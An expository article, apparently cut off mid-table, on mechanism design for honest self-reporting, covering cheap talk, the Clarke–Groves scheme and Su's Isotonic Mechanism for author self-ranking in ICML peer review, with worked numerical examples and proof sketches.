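# Truthful reporting by strategic parties in ranking and audit mechanisms

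## Asking an interested party to report on itself

People who judge the quality or safety of something often depend on its owner for information, and the owner gains from a favourable verdict. A company selling off its leased cars knows which of them break down, while the buyer has only a valuation agency's rating to go by. Mechanism design is the branch of economic theory that deals with such situations. *Mechanism Design Theory* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2007) traces the field to Leonid Hurwicz, who in 1960 described a mechanism as a system in which participants send messages and a rule, fixed in advance, assigns an outcome to every combination of messages. In 1972 he added the question of which rules give self-interested participants an incentive to report honestly.

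Academic peer review is a current example. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) received 26,600 valid submissions in 2026. A paper at such a conference typically gets three to five review scores, often on a scale of 1 to 8 or 1 to 10. *Rejoinder* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats the average of those scores as a noisy estimate of the paper's quality. An author with several submissions usually has a fair idea which is best, but she has a stake in the result, so the organisers cannot assume she will report it truthfully.

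*Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews*, by Su and Su, describes a policy that asked authors only to rank their own papers. Authors did this right after the submission deadline, before any review scores existed. The organisers later adjusted the review scores to agree with the ranking. Where the adjustment was large, they flagged the paper to its area chair (the researcher who oversees its reviews), who could recruit an extra reviewer or look at the reviews again. The ranking did not itself decide whether a paper was accepted.

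Su (2022), in *A Truthful Owner-Assisted Scoring Mechanism*, puts the situation in general form. An *owner* (here the author) has several items. Item *i* has a true score *R*ᵢ, and the owner knows enough about the true scores to answer the question put to her. An *appraiser* (here the conference) sees only a *raw score* for each item,

*y*ᵢ = *R*ᵢ + *z*ᵢ,

where *z*ᵢ is the reviewers' error. The owner's *report* is her choice of one answer from a list that the appraiser has drawn up, such as "A is better than B" and "B is better than A". From the raw scores and the report the appraiser computes an *adjusted score* for each item. The appraiser wants adjusted scores close to the true ones. The owner has no use for accuracy, since she knows her items already; she wants the largest *payoff*, meaning whatever the adjusted scores bring her in acceptances, prizes or sale prices.

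### Why a bare claim carries little

Suppose the conference asked each author to score her own papers and used those scores. The author in Su's model would report higher scores than she believes her papers deserve. The conference could subtract a point from every score, but authors would expect this and add the point back.

Economists call a message cheap talk when it affects payoffs only through the listener's response. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) uses a job interview to show how the credibility of such a message depends on what the speaker wants. A firm can offer Sally a demanding job or an undemanding one. It earns 1 if she is able and gets the demanding job, 3 if she is less able and gets the undemanding one, and nothing from a mismatch. In the first version of the example, Sally also prefers the job that matches her ability. If she is able, she gets 2 from the demanding job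 and 0 from the undemanding one. If she is less able, she gets 0 from the demanding job and 1 from the undemanding one. She therefore tells the firm her true ability, and the firm can believe her.

If we change one number, so that the demanding job is worth 2 to Sally whatever her ability, both types will claim to be able and the firm will learn nothing from the claim. If the firm thinks the two types equally likely, it expects 0.5 from offering the demanding job and 1.5 from offering the undemanding one, so it offers everybody the undemanding one. The able Sally gets 0 when she could have had 2, even though she had no wish to deceive anyone, because the firm cannot tell her from someone who would.

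Most real conflicts of interest lie between these two. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982) models a better-informed sender who ends up revealing only a range in which the truth lies. Suppose quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the owner wants the listener to believe a figure 0.1 above the truth. Owners can't credibly report exact figures, because everyone would add 0.1, but they can credibly say "low" below 0.3 and "high" above it. The listener then expects 0.15 on hearing "low" and 0.65 on hearing "high". An owner at 0.28 would like the listener to believe 0.38. "Low" falls short of that by 0.23 and "high" overshoots it by 0.27, so she truthfully says "low". As the owner's bias grows, the cut-off falls, and at a bias of 0.25 it reaches zero and the listener learns nothing from the report. An author who wants the highest possible score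 for her paper has a bias well above that.

An interested party whose claims about individual items are not credible may still be believed when it compares them, which matters for rankings. *Comparative cheap talk* (Chakraborty and Harbaugh, 2007) considers a professor who overpraises her students so much that no employer would believe her about any one of them. The employer may still believe her when she says that one student is better than another, because praising the first this way means criticizing the second, so she cannot inflate both. In a very large class, a full ranking gives the employer nearly all of the professor's information. Chakraborty and Harbaugh's *Persuasion by Cheap Talk* goes further, showing that an expert whose preferences do not depend on the truth at all can always make some credible comparative statement.

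So comparisons have some credibility even without independent scores behind them, but that credibility is fragile. Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2007) find that it often breaks down when the speaker's incentives differ greatly between items. For example, a stock analyst who earns more for promoting one particular stock has an obvious reason to rank it first. The listener may also ignore what the speaker says. Farrell and Rabin point out that this is always consistent with rational behaviour, as is the speaker saying anything at all because they expect to be ignored, although Farrell and Rabin consider this outcome absurd when both sides would gain from talking.

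### What counts as a truthful mechanism

A mechanism goes beyond cheap talk because the appraiser commits in advance to what each report will lead to. Su calls the appraiser's question truthful if the owner's expected payoff from the correct answer is at least as high as from any other answer:

E[payoff from the true report] ≥ E[payoff from any other report].

E stands for the average over the reviewers' errors. "At least as high" allows ties, so a conference that collected rankings and threw them away would pass the test, because no author could gain by lying. An appraiser therefore needs answers that are useful as well as truthful.

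The strongest version of the idea, which Hurwicz used, makes honesty a dominant strategy, meaning the best choice *whatever the other participants do*. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences gives the example of a group deciding whether to build a bridge, under a scheme due to Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves. Each person reports what the bridge is worth to him. If the reports add up to more than the cost, the group builds it, and each person pays the cost minus the total that all the others reported. Say the bridge costs 100 and the others report 70 in all. One villager will then pay 30 if the bridge is built, and his own report affects only whether it is built. If the bridge is worth 40 to him, an honest report gets it built and leaves him 10 ahead. If it is worth 20, reporting more than 30 would get it built and leave him 10 behind. The same reasoning holds if the others report 50 or 90,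 even if they are lying.

Few rules are this robust. In the Clarke–Groves scheme, the payments generally don't add up to the cost of the bridge, and Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite showed in the 1970s that in quite general settings the only rule with honest dominant strategies is to let one person dictate the outcome. Much of the later theory therefore requires only that honesty be a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, meaning that it is each person's best choice if the others are honest too, on average over what they might know. This weaker requirement permits a scheme whose payments do balance. But a villager who suspects his neighbours of exaggerating no longer has a guarantee that honesty is his best choice, and there may be worse equilibria that the group could end up in instead.

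Su's basic model has one owner, so she doesn't have to guess what rivals will report. Honesty is her best policy *in expectation* over the errors in the raw scores, but in a particular year an author may well regret it. If the reviewers happen to rate her weaker paper far above her stronger one, a false ranking would have fitted the scores and could have left her better off. An author who already knew her scores could exploit such errors, so the appraiser has to collect the ranking before she sees the scores.

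By the revelation principle, if a mechanism produces an outcome in equilibrium, some direct mechanism can produce the same outcome by asking participants for their private information, with honest reporting as an equilibrium. The designer works out what message each participant would have sent under the original rules, given the information they report, and applies those rules to the messages. A lie could therefore only lead to a result that the participant could have sought under the original rules but chose not to.

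The principle is consistent with the claim that authors exaggerate when a conference asks them for exact scores, because it leaves the designer free to decide how to use the answers. A conference could ask for exact scores, promise to use only their order, and give authors the same incentives as if it had asked for a ranking. Su's appraiser, however, must take the report at face value and choose, from the scores that fit it, those closest to the raw scores. The choice of question therefore matters a great deal.

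### What the owner wants from the scores

Whether an owner gains from being honest depends on how her payoff rises with the score. A payoff is *convex* if each additional point is worth at least as much as the last, and *concave* if it is worth at most as much. It is *separable* if the total is the sum of a separate payoff for each item.

Suppose an owner has two items, scored 9 and 1, and the appraiser replaces both scores with their average, 5. The scores still total 10, but the owner's total payoff may change.

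| Payoff from a score *s* | Scores 9 and 1 | Scores 5 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| *s*² (convex) | 81 + 1 = 82 | 25 + 25 = 50 |
| *s* (a straight line) | 9 + 1 = 10 | 5 + 5 = 10 |
| √*s* (concave) | 3 + 1 = 4 | 2.24 + 2.24 = 4.47 |

Suppose one point moves from the better item to the worse, changing their scores from 9 and 1 to 8 and 2. With the squared payoff, the owner loses 17 on the better item and gains only 3 on the worse. With the square root, the owner loses 0.17 and gains 0.41. A rule that averages scores when a report looks suspicious therefore penalises an owner with a convex payoff and rewards one with a concave payoff.

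Su assumes a convex, separable payoff for his main result and defends convexity with an example from conferences. A higher score can turn a poster into a talk, which brings slightly more attention, and a still higher one can turn the talk into a best-paper award, which brings far more. Diamond prices also rise faster at the top of the grading scale. He argues that diminishing marginal utility, by which each further unit of a good is worth less to its owner than the last, does not apply because it concerns the quantity of a good, while a score measures quality. His argument seems fair for prizes but is harder to accept for an author who needs only one more acceptance to graduate, because points above the acceptance line are worth little to her.

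Separability can also fail. For an author who cares only about her highest-scoring paper, the averaging lowers her payoff from 9 to 5, and no sum of separate payoffs for the two papers reproduces that. A manufacturer whose licence depends on its worst product has a *weakest-link payoff*, which the averaging raises from 1 to 5.

### Independent scores or audits

A claim is informative only if its consequences suit the party making it when it is true but not when it is false. *The Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences in Memory of Alfred Nobel*, a page on the 2007 award for mechanism design, gives the example of companies that know their own costs of cutting emissions. A regulator who is lenient with high-cost firms must also induce them to keep their activity low, because otherwise every firm will claim high costs.

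One way to discourage false reports is to tie the report to independent scores. Su (2021) proposed the Isotonic Mechanism, the rule that ICML adopted, in *You Are the Best Reviewer of Your Own Papers*. It changes the raw scores as little as possible to make them agree with the owner's ranking. Where the ranking and scores conflict, it averages the scores, and a false ranking tends to cause more averaging than a true one. The other way is to check some reports and punish the false ones, with a penalty large enough, given the chance of a check, to outweigh the gain from lying.

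The Isotonic Mechanism and auditing require the appraiser to know very different things. For the Isotonic Mechanism, he needs a raw score, even a poor one, for every item he wants to adjust, but he never has to find out the truth about any of them. The errors in the scores must be *exchangeable*, which means that their joint distribution stays the same when someone relabels the items; reviewers who favor one particular paper would violate this condition. The owner must also have at least two items. Su proves that with a single item, no informative question keeps every owner with a convex payoff honest. An auditor doesn't need raw scores and can deal with an owner who has one item, but he must be able to establish the truth about any item he inspects. An inspector can measure a chimney's emissions, but there is no comparable way to measure a paper's quality.

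The Isotonic Mechanism and audits also differ in what the appraiser must be able to enforce. Under the Isotonic Mechanism, he has to keep to the announced formula, and the adjusted scores have to matter to the owner in the way the theory assumes, but he doesn't have to accuse or fine anyone. At ICML in 2026, the scores only guided the area chairs' attention, and Su and colleagues expect the incentives from such a use to be weaker and less predictable than if the scores decided acceptance. The mechanism also depends on the shape of the owner's payoff, which the appraiser cannot see. With audits, that shape matters less than the size of the gain from lying, but the appraiser must be able to impose and collect a penalty.

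In the limiting case of checking, information is verifiable, so a party can withhold what it knows but cannot lie about it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with an older family of models that make this assumption. ICML could accept silence from authors because it made ranking optional and handled the papers of those who declined as in earlier years. An appraiser who relies on penalties cannot accept silence so easily, because an owner with something to hide will prefer not to report at all unless the appraiser can compel her to or controls something she needs, such as a licence to sell.

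## How a reported ranking changes the scores, and why the true one pays best

The Isotonic Mechanism takes its name from isotonic regression, a statistical method for fitting numbers that have to run in a known order. The owner first ranks her items from best to worst, before anyone has scored them. The reviewers then give each item a raw score, *y*ᵢ = *R*ᵢ + *z*ᵢ. Finally, the appraiser looks for adjusted scores that agree with the ranking and are as close as possible to the raw ones. If the owner has ranked her items 1, 2, …, *n*, he chooses the scores *r*₁, …, *r*ₙ that minimise

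(*y*₁ − *r*₁)² + (*y*₂ − *r*₂)² + … + (*y*ₙ − *r*ₙ)²

subject to *r*₁ ≥ *r*₂ ≥ … ≥ *r*ₙ.

For a different ranking, the appraiser writes the inequalities in that order instead. Tied scores count as agreeing with the ranking. Only one list of scores gives the minimum, so the ranking and the raw scores determine the result, and the appraiser makes no judgement of his own.

### Pooling scores that contradict the ranking

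An author's three papers get raw scores of 6, 8 and 3, and she has ranked them 1, 2, 3 from best to worst. The reviewers scored paper 2 above paper 1, which contradicts her ranking. The appraiser could raise paper 1 to 8 or lower paper 2 to 6, but either would make a squared change of 4. Moving both to 7 makes a total squared change of only 1 + 1 = 2, the smallest possible for scores that fit the ranking. Paper 3 is already in the right place, so the adjusted scores are 7, 7 and 3.

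This averaging is called pooling, and the procedure for longer lists is the pool adjacent violators algorithm. The appraiser writes the raw scores in the reported order and reads down the list. When a score is higher than the one just above it, he replaces both with their average and treats them as one block. If the next score is higher than the block's average, he adds it to the block and averages all its scores again. If a block's new average is higher than the score or block above it, he merges those too. He stops when no score is higher than the one above it.

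With the order 3, 1, 2, for example, the list is 3, 6, 8. He pools 3 and 6, making each 4.5. Because 8 is higher than 4.5, he then pools all three, making each 17/3, or about 5.67. The same raw scores give the following results under each of the six possible rankings.

| Reported order, best first | Raw scores in that order | Adjusted scores in that order | Sum of their squares |
|---|---|---|---|
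| 2, 1, 3 | 8, 6, 3 | 8, 6, 3 | 109 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 6, 8, 3 | 7, 7, 3 | 107 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 8, 3, 6 | 8, 4.5, 4.5 | 104.5 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 6, 3, 8 | 6, 5.5, 5.5 | 96.5 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 3, 6, 8 | 5.67, 5.67, 5.67 | 96.3 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 3, 8, 6 | 5.67, 5.67, 5.67 | 96.3 |

The adjusted scores add up to 17 in every row because averaging a block doesn't change its total. An author's ranking therefore affects only how the appraiser spreads the points over her papers. The more her ranking contradicts the reviewers, the more evenly he tends to spread them. If her payoff is the sum of the squared scores, she wants the points spread as unevenly as possible.

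The order 2, 1, 3 would suit her best, regardless of her opinion of the papers. She ranks them before the scores exist, so she has to work out which order is likely to agree with the scores.

The appraiser would get the same adjusted scores using any distance from a broad family called Bregman divergences, which includes the squared distance.

### The assumptions and the theorem

The first of Su's three assumptions is that the owner knows the true order of her items. She doesn't have to know their true scores or how large the reviewers' errors tend to be.

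The second condition is that the errors are exchangeable. Independent errors from a single distribution meet this condition, but so do errors with a common component. If reviewers have lost interest in the research area that all of an author's papers belong to, the errors are no longer independent, but they are still exchangeable. The errors don't need to average zero either, so the condition still holds if reviewers take a point off every paper. Su also considers papers with different numbers of reviewers. An average of five scores is less noisy than an average of three, but the errors are still exchangeable as long as the number of reviewers comes from the same random process for every paper, independently of the others.

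The third assumption concerns the payoff, which has to be the sum of one convex function *U* applied to each adjusted score:

payoff = *U*(*r*₁) + *U*(*r*₂) + … + *U*(*r*ₙ).

In one of Su's examples, the payoff is zero up to some score and rises linearly from there. He assumes that *U* never falls as the score rises, which is natural, but the proof does not need it. In *Recommending Best Paper Awards for ML/AI Conferences via the Isotonic Mechanism*, Wen, Su and colleagues (2026) apply the mechanism to choosing prize-winning papers, where convexity is relatively easy to defend.

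Under these assumptions, reporting the true ranking gives the owner an expected payoff at least as high as reporting any other ranking (Theorem 1 of the 2021 paper). Su published a longer version of the paper in *Operations Research* in December 2025.

The theorem holds for every convex *U*, so the appraiser doesn't need to know which one a particular owner has. The owner doesn't need to calculate anything either. For example, an author with a convex payoff who knows which of her papers is better can say so without modelling the reviewers.

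### An example with two papers

An author has two papers with true scores of 4 and 2, and her payoff is the sum of the squared adjusted scores. The reviewers overrate one paper by 1.5 and underrate the other by 1.5, and each paper is equally likely to be the overrated one.

| Errors | Raw scores | Adjusted scores and payoff, true ranking | Adjusted scores and payoff, reversed ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
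| −1.5, +1.5 | 2.5, 3.5 | 3, 3: payoff 18 | 2.5, 3.5: payoff 18.5 |
| +1.5, −1.5 | 5.5, 0.5 | 5.5, 0.5: payoff 30.5 | 3, 3: payoff 18 |
| Average | | 24.25 | 18.25 |

In the first draw the author would have done slightly better by lying, but on average honesty is worth 6 more to her.

The ranking is in effect a bet on which paper the reviewers will prefer. The raw scores total 6 in both draws, so if she bets wrongly, both papers get 3 and her payoff is 3² + 3² = 18. If she bets correctly, the papers keep the gap between their scores, which adds half the square of that gap to her payoff. The gap is 5 points when the better paper comes out ahead, which adds 12.5, but only 1 point when the weaker paper does, which adds 0.5. The two rankings are equally likely to be correct here, but the truthful one adds far more when it is.

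Su's proof compares truth and lie across draws, because within one of the two draws the liar does better. In the first draw, an honest author's top-ranked paper has the error −1.5 and her other paper has +1.5. A lying author has the same errors in the second draw, because she has put the weaker paper on top and that paper now has −1.5. Both authors get 18. In the remaining two cases, the honest author in the second draw and the liar in the first, the top-ranked paper has +1.5 and the other has −1.5. There the honest author gets 30.5 and the liar 18.5, so in each pair the honest author gets at least as much as the liar.

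Exchangeability makes the two draws equally likely, which is the only reason we can pair them. It lets us attach the errors to places in the ranking and ignore which paper occupies each place.

### Why the true ranking wins in general

The general proof extends this comparison to any number of items. We number the items so that *R*₁ ≥ *R*₂ ≥ … ≥ *R*ₙ, which makes 1, 2, …, *n* the true ranking. We then fix a set of errors and give *z*₁ to the item the owner ranks first, *z*₂ to the second, and so on. For both the true ranking and a false one, we list the raw scores from the top place to the bottom, so the two lists have the same errors in the same places. The payoff treats all items alike, so it does not matter which item ends up with which score.

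Both lists contain all the true scores and all the errors, so they have the same total. Pooling preserves each list's total, so the adjusted totals are also equal.

**At every place, the honest list's running total is at least as high as the other list's.** The running total is the sum of the scores from the top down to that place. An honest owner puts her best items first, so the true scores of her first *k* items add up to at least as much as those of any other *k* items. The errors in those places are the same in both lists, so they don't affect the comparison. The two totals are equal at the bottom, where they include every item. In Su's terms, the honest list majorizes the other in the natural order.

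Ordinary majorization uses the same comparison, but we first sort each list from largest to smallest. The list that majorizes the other is more unequal, with more of its total concentrated in its largest entries. For instance, (9, 1) majorizes (5, 5) because 9 is more than 5 and both lists add up to 10. The raw scores are not always in descending order, so at this point we have only the natural-order version.

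**Pooling keeps the running totals in that order.** This is the step where Su had to prove something new. If we plot the running totals as points from left to right, starting at zero, and stretch a string tightly over the top of them from the first point to the last, the string's heights are the running totals of the pooled scores. For the raw scores 6, 8, 3, the points have heights 0, 6, 14 and 17. The point at 6 lies below the straight line from 0 to 14, so the string passes over it at 7. The string's heights are then 0, 7, 14 and 17, and its steps are the same pooled scores as before, 7, 7 and 3.

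If a second set of points starts and ends at the same heights as the first but never rises above it in between, a string over the second set can't lie above the string over the first. So after pooling, the honest list's running totals are still at least as high as the other list's.

Su's own proof breaks the difference between the two lists into transfers, each moving some points from one place to a later one. If the appraiser pooled both places into one block, a small enough transfer doesn't change the pooled scores. If the places are in different blocks, the earlier block loses what the later one gains, so no running total can rise.

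Three papers with true scores of 8, 5 and 1 illustrate these steps. Let the errors be −2 for the first place, +2 for the second and 0 for the third, and let the false ranking swap the last two papers.

| | Scores | First | First two | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw, true ranking | 6, 7, 1 | 6 | 13 | 14 |
| Raw, false ranking | 6, 3, 5 | 6 | 9 | 14 |
| Adjusted, true ranking | 6.5, 6.5, 1 | 6.5 | 13 | 14 |
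| Adjusted, false ranking | 6, 4, 4 | 6 | 10 | 14 |

The appraiser has to pool scores under both rankings here, because the errors leave the scores out of order even under the true ranking. The honest author still has the higher running totals before and after pooling.

**Convexity makes the honest payoff at least as high.** Adjusted scores are always in descending order, so sorting them changes nothing and the honest list majorizes the other in the ordinary sense. By an inequality due to Hardy, Littlewood and Pólya, the sum of any convex function over the honest list is then at least as large as its sum over the other.

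The reason is that we can turn the more equal list into the less equal one by moving points from lower scores to higher ones. In the example, we turn 6, 4, 4 into 6.5, 6.5, 1 by taking 3 points from the last paper and giving 0.5 to the first and 2.5 to the second. With a convex payoff, adding points to a higher score raises the total at least as much as taking the same number from a lower score reduces it, so no such transfer can reduce the total. In the example, the sum of squares rises from 68 to 85.5.

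The honest owner's payoff is therefore at least as high for every fixed set of errors, and so also on average. Because the errors are exchangeable, the same is true in the real situation, where errors belong to papers and not to places.

The proof uses the payoff only in its last step, so Su can extend the theorem to any payoff that is Schur-convex, meaning that it never falls when the scores become more unequal in the sense of majorization. The result depends heavily on convexity because a concave payoff reverses the final inequality, and the same proof then shows that no ranking gives a lower payoff than the true one.

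### When honesty is strictly best

The theorem allows a false ranking to do as well as the true one, in which case the owner might report either. Su shows that honesty is strictly best if no two items have the same true score and *U* is strictly convex, meaning that each further point is worth more than the last. With exchangeable errors, there is always some chance that the errors come out in descending order from the top place to the bottom. The honest list then needs no pooling, and its adjusted scores are strictly more unequal than those from any false ranking. In all other cases honesty does at least as well as a false ranking, so its expected utility is strictly higher. If some items have equal true scores, the owner can put those in any order among themselves, but any other departure from the truth lowers her expected utility.

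An author loses more by misranking her papers when they differ more in quality. If the reviewers make no errors and the payoff is the sum of squares, reversing the order of papers with true scores of 4 and 2 reduces her payoff from 20 to 18. With true scores of 9 and 1, she loses 32. Su notes that this loss grows without limit as the true scores move apart. An author gains little by carefully ranking two nearly equal papers, but the appraiser doesn't lose much if their order is wrong.

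A straight-line payoff is convex but not strictly convex. An owner with this payoff gets the same amount from every ranking, because the total score is fixed. Something similar can happen with a payoff that is zero up to a score of 6 and rises from there. If an author's two papers are both around 3 and the errors are small, she will get nothing whatever she reports. She has no reason to lie, but if ranking takes any effort, she also has no reason to do it carefully.

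### When the errors favour one item

Exchangeability fails when the owner knows that reviewers will be kinder to one of her items than to another. We can see how much this matters by changing the odds in the two-paper example. Let *p* be the chance that the reviewers underrate the better paper and overrate the weaker one. The honest author gains 12.5 over the liar when the errors go her way and loses 0.5 when they don't, so her average advantage is

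12.5 × (1 − *p*) − 0.5 × *p* = 12.5 − 13*p*.

This is positive until *p* reaches about 0.96. A moderate bias against the better paper therefore wouldn't tempt her to lie.

The margin is much smaller when the papers are close in quality. If their true scores are 4 and 3.8 and the errors are the same size as before, the gap between the raw scores is 3.2 when the better paper comes out ahead and 2.8 when the weaker one does. Half the squares of these gaps are 5.12 and 3.92, so lying becomes the better choice once *p* exceeds about 0.57. An author with two similar papers, one of them on a fashionable topic, may well believe that *p* is at least that high. She would then do best to rank the fashionable paper first, and the appraiser would learn which paper she expects reviewers to prefer instead of which one she thinks is better.

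The ends of the scoring scale cause another difficulty. On a scale of 1 to 10, reviewers can overrate a paper with a true score of 5 by three points, but not one with a true score of 9. The possible errors depend on the paper's quality, so they aren't exchangeable. *Isotonic Mechanism for Exponential Family Estimation in Machine Learning Peer Review* (2023), by Yan, Su and Fan, handles some such cases by allowing raw scores from an exponential family, a large class of probability distributions that includes the normal and the binomial. The binomial could describe how many of five reviewers recommend a paper, if each does so independently and with the same probability. Yan, Su and Fan find that authors still have an incentive to rank accurately if their payoff is a sum of convex functions of the adjusted scores. This relaxes the assumption that every error follows the same pattern, but it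 doesn't help with reviewers who favour a topic for reasons unrelated to quality.

### Owners who don't know the exact order

Authors don't always know which of their papers is best, so Su also compares rankings that are both wrong. If swapping two papers in one ranking moves the better paper up, the new ranking is more consistent with the truth and gives the author at least as much utility on average. The same holds after any number of such swaps. For example, if the true scores are 8, 5 and 1 and an author has put the papers in the order 1, 5, 8, she can improve her ranking by swapping the first and last, even if she thinks she may still have made other mistakes.

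Su's exact condition, which comes directly from the proof, is slightly broader. He lists the true scores in the order of each ranking and compares their running totals. If one ranking's running totals are never lower than the other's, reporting it is at least as good for the party. For example, the order 100, 0, 1, 10 meets this condition against 10, 1, 0, 100 and beats it, although no series of improving swaps connects the two. The first order wrongly puts 0 above 1, which the second does not, but having 100 at the top matters much more.

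Many pairs of rankings don't meet even this condition, and then the better choice depends on the payoff. Take the true scores 8, 5 and 1 again, and assume that the reviewers make no errors. One author swaps her top two papers, which puts the scores in the order 5, 8, 1, and the appraiser pools them into 6.5, 6.5, 1. Another swaps her bottom two, and 8, 1, 5 becomes 8, 3, 3. The running totals before pooling are 5, 13, 14 and 8, 9, 14, so neither ranking dominates. If the payoff is the sum of squares, the first author gets 85.5 and the second gets 82. If only points above 7 count, the first gets 0 and the second gets 1. The true ranking gets 90 and 1, so it does at least as well as either of them under both payoffs.

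Su's result requires the owner to know which of two rankings is more consistent. An author who is unsure may not know this, and a convex payoff can then give her a reason to gamble. Suppose she knows her first paper has a true score of 5, but thinks her second, more speculative paper has an 80% chance of being a 4 and a 20% chance of being an 8. The second paper's expected score is 4.8, and it is probably the worse of the two, so most people would call it honest to rank it second. Assume again that the reviewers make no errors and that her payoff is the sum of squares.

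| True score of the speculative paper | Payoff if she ranks it second | Payoff if she ranks it first |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (80%) | 25 + 16 = 41 | 2 × 4.5² = 40.5 |
| 8 (20%) | 2 × 6.5² = 84.5 | 25 + 64 = 89 |
| Average | 49.7 | 50.2 |

The author does better by ranking this paper first. If it turns out to be a 4, she loses only half a point by misranking it, and if it's an 8, she avoids having its score pooled with the other's. Small errors by the reviewers wouldn't change this. Su says an author is better off reporting the ranking that is most accurate as far as she knows, which is too strong as a general claim about uncertain authors.

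The theorem still applies if the author is unsure about all her papers to the same degree and in the same way. Her uncertainty then acts like additional reviewer error, and as long as the combined errors are exchangeable, she should rank the papers by her best estimates of their true scores. But an author who knows that one paper's true score is much less certain than the others may have a reason to rank that paper too high.

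### Partial adjustments and extra items

An appraiser who suspects that owners make mistakes might not want to follow their rankings fully. Su suggests two softer rules. Under the first, the appraiser takes a weighted average of the raw and adjusted scores. Under the second, he allows some disagreement with the ranking but penalizes it, and a parameter λ (lambda) sets how heavily the penalty weighs against changes to the raw scores. With raw scores of 6 and 8 and a ranking that puts the first item on top, a λ of 0.5 moves each score by half a point, to 6.5 and 7.5. At a λ of 1 or more, both scores become 7, as in the original mechanism.

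Proving that owners stay honest under these rules is harder. Su proves it for the second rule with two items, but his method of pairing up the errors does not extend to three or more. The 2021 paper leaves that case open, along with the question of whether the weighted average keeps owners honest. An appraiser who softens the adjustment to protect against mistakes may therefore lose the guarantee of honest reports.

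The theorem also takes the owner's items as given, although an author can choose what to submit. Su points out that an author could add a poor paper and honestly rank it last. Suppose her two real papers have raw scores of 6 and 3. If the reviewers give the extra paper a 4, the appraiser pools the 3 and the 4, and her second paper rises to 3.5. If they give it a 1, her other papers' scores don't change. Adding a paper at the bottom of the ranking can raise the final scores of the papers above it but never lower them, as long as it doesn't affect the raw scores reviewers give those papers.

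As a remedy, Su proposes screening out very poor submissions before the adjustment. But an extra paper helps only when its raw score is higher than that of the paper ranked above it, which rarely happens with a very poor paper. The extra papers that would help an author most are only a little worse than her real ones and would probably pass the screening.

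## Which questions an owner will answer truthfully

A ranking doesn't show how good the items are or how far apart they are in quality, so an appraiser might want to ask for more. If the owner doesn't know the whole order, the appraiser may have to ask for less. The theorem on the Isotonic Mechanism covers only the full ranking, and Su then considers which other questions an owner would answer truthfully.

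### Questions as regions of possible scores

Su models a question as a *knowledge partition*. The true scores of *n* items form a single point in *n*-dimensional space, which the appraiser divides into regions that overlap only at their edges. The owner answers by naming the region she claims contains the true scores. As with a ranking, she does this before the reviewers score anything. The appraiser then chooses the point in that region closest to the reviewers' raw scores.

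With two items, the space is a plane and each point is a pair of scores. Asking which item is better divides the plane along the diagonal *x*₁ = *x*₂. Asking whether the first item deserves at least a 6 divides it along the vertical line *x*₁ = 6. A full ranking of *n* items divides the space into *n*! regions, or 6 for three items and 120 for five.

Su's theorem concerns questions that keep the owner honest whatever her true scores are, for every convex payoff that never falls as the score rises, and for every distribution of errors that meets his assumptions. He proves that the boundary between any two neighbouring regions must then consist of flat pieces, each of them lying where two items tie:

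*x*ᵢ = *x*ⱼ for some pair of items *i* and *j*.

The owner can therefore always find the right answer to such a question by comparing her items two at a time.

### Why the boundaries must lie on ties

Suppose the appraiser asks whether an author's first paper is at least two points better than her second. The boundary between "yes" and "no" is then *x*₁ − *x*₂ = 2, not a tie. Her true scores are 5.5 and 4.5, the reviewers make no errors, and her payoff is the sum of the squared scores. If she truthfully answers "no", the scores stay the same and she gets 50.5. If she answers "yes", the appraiser changes the scores to 6 and 4, the closest pair that is two points apart, and she gets 52. The lie moves half a point from her weaker paper to her better one, which benefits an owner with a convex payoff.

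Su shows that there is a similar incentive to lie at any boundary point where all the scores are different. He considers two owners whose true scores are just on opposite sides of such a point and equally far from it, and again assumes that the reviewers make no errors. An honest owner keeps her true scores, while a lie moves them almost exactly to the boundary point. If both owners are to prefer honesty under every convex payoff, both must have running totals, counted from the largest score down, that are at least as high as those at the boundary point. But the two owners' scores differ from the boundary point by exactly opposite amounts, which are too small to change the order of the scores. Any running total that is higher than the boundary point's for one owner is therefore lower for the other, so at least one of them would rather lie under some convex payoff.

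The argument fails at a tie because crossing the tie changes which item scores higher. If two items are tied at 5, moving half a point from one to the other gives either 5.5 and 4.5 or 4.5 and 5.5. Both pairs are more unequal than the tie, so an owner with either pair would lose by a lie that pools the two scores.

### Levels, single items and the finest question

Comparisons between items don't change if we add the same constant to all the true scores or multiply them all by the same positive number. An author whose papers deserve 9, 8 and 7 has to give the same answer as one whose papers deserve 3, 2 and 1. So no truthful question in this class can reveal absolute levels, such as whether any of a manufacturer's products is safe enough to sell.

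No informative question will keep an owner with a single item honest. Su's proof starts from the fact that any such question divides the line of possible scores into regions, at least one of which has an upper end. Suppose the possible answers are "below 5" and "5 or above", the true score is 4.5, and the reviewers make no errors. The honest answer leaves the score at 4.5, and the false one raises it to 5. With several items, the appraiser can choose a question for which a false answer lowers one item's score by as much as it raises another's, but with a single item there is no other score to lower.

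If we draw every possible boundary between pairs of items, we get the *n*! rankings and can't divide them further. The most detailed question in this class therefore asks for a full ranking, and every other truthful question merges some of the rankings. For example, "Which of your three papers is worst?" merges the six rankings into three pairs.

The appraiser has some reason to prefer finer questions if the owner can answer them. Su compares two truthful answers, one a narrower version of the other, when the errors are independent and normally distributed. He proves that the narrower answer gives scores at least as accurate as the broader one does when the errors are very small or very large, and conjectures that the same holds for errors in between.

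### A comparison question that invites a lie

Boundaries that lie on ties are necessary for honesty but not sufficient. Su's counterexample is the yes-or-no question of whether the order 1, 2, …, *n* is exactly right. With two items, this is the ordinary ranking question and the owner will answer honestly, but with three or more, she may do better by denying a ranking she knows to be correct.

Suppose an author's three papers have true scores of almost exactly 5, with paper 1 slightly ahead of paper 2 and paper 2 slightly ahead of paper 3. The errors are +2, 0 and −2, and each way of assigning them to the papers is equally likely. The table leaves out the small differences in true score and shows her payoff as the sum of squares.

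| Raw scores of papers 1, 2, 3 | Adjusted scores and payoff after "yes" | Adjusted scores and payoff after "no" |
|---|---|---|
| 7, 5, 3 | 7, 5, 3: payoff 83 | 6, 6, 3 or 7, 4, 4: payoff 81 |
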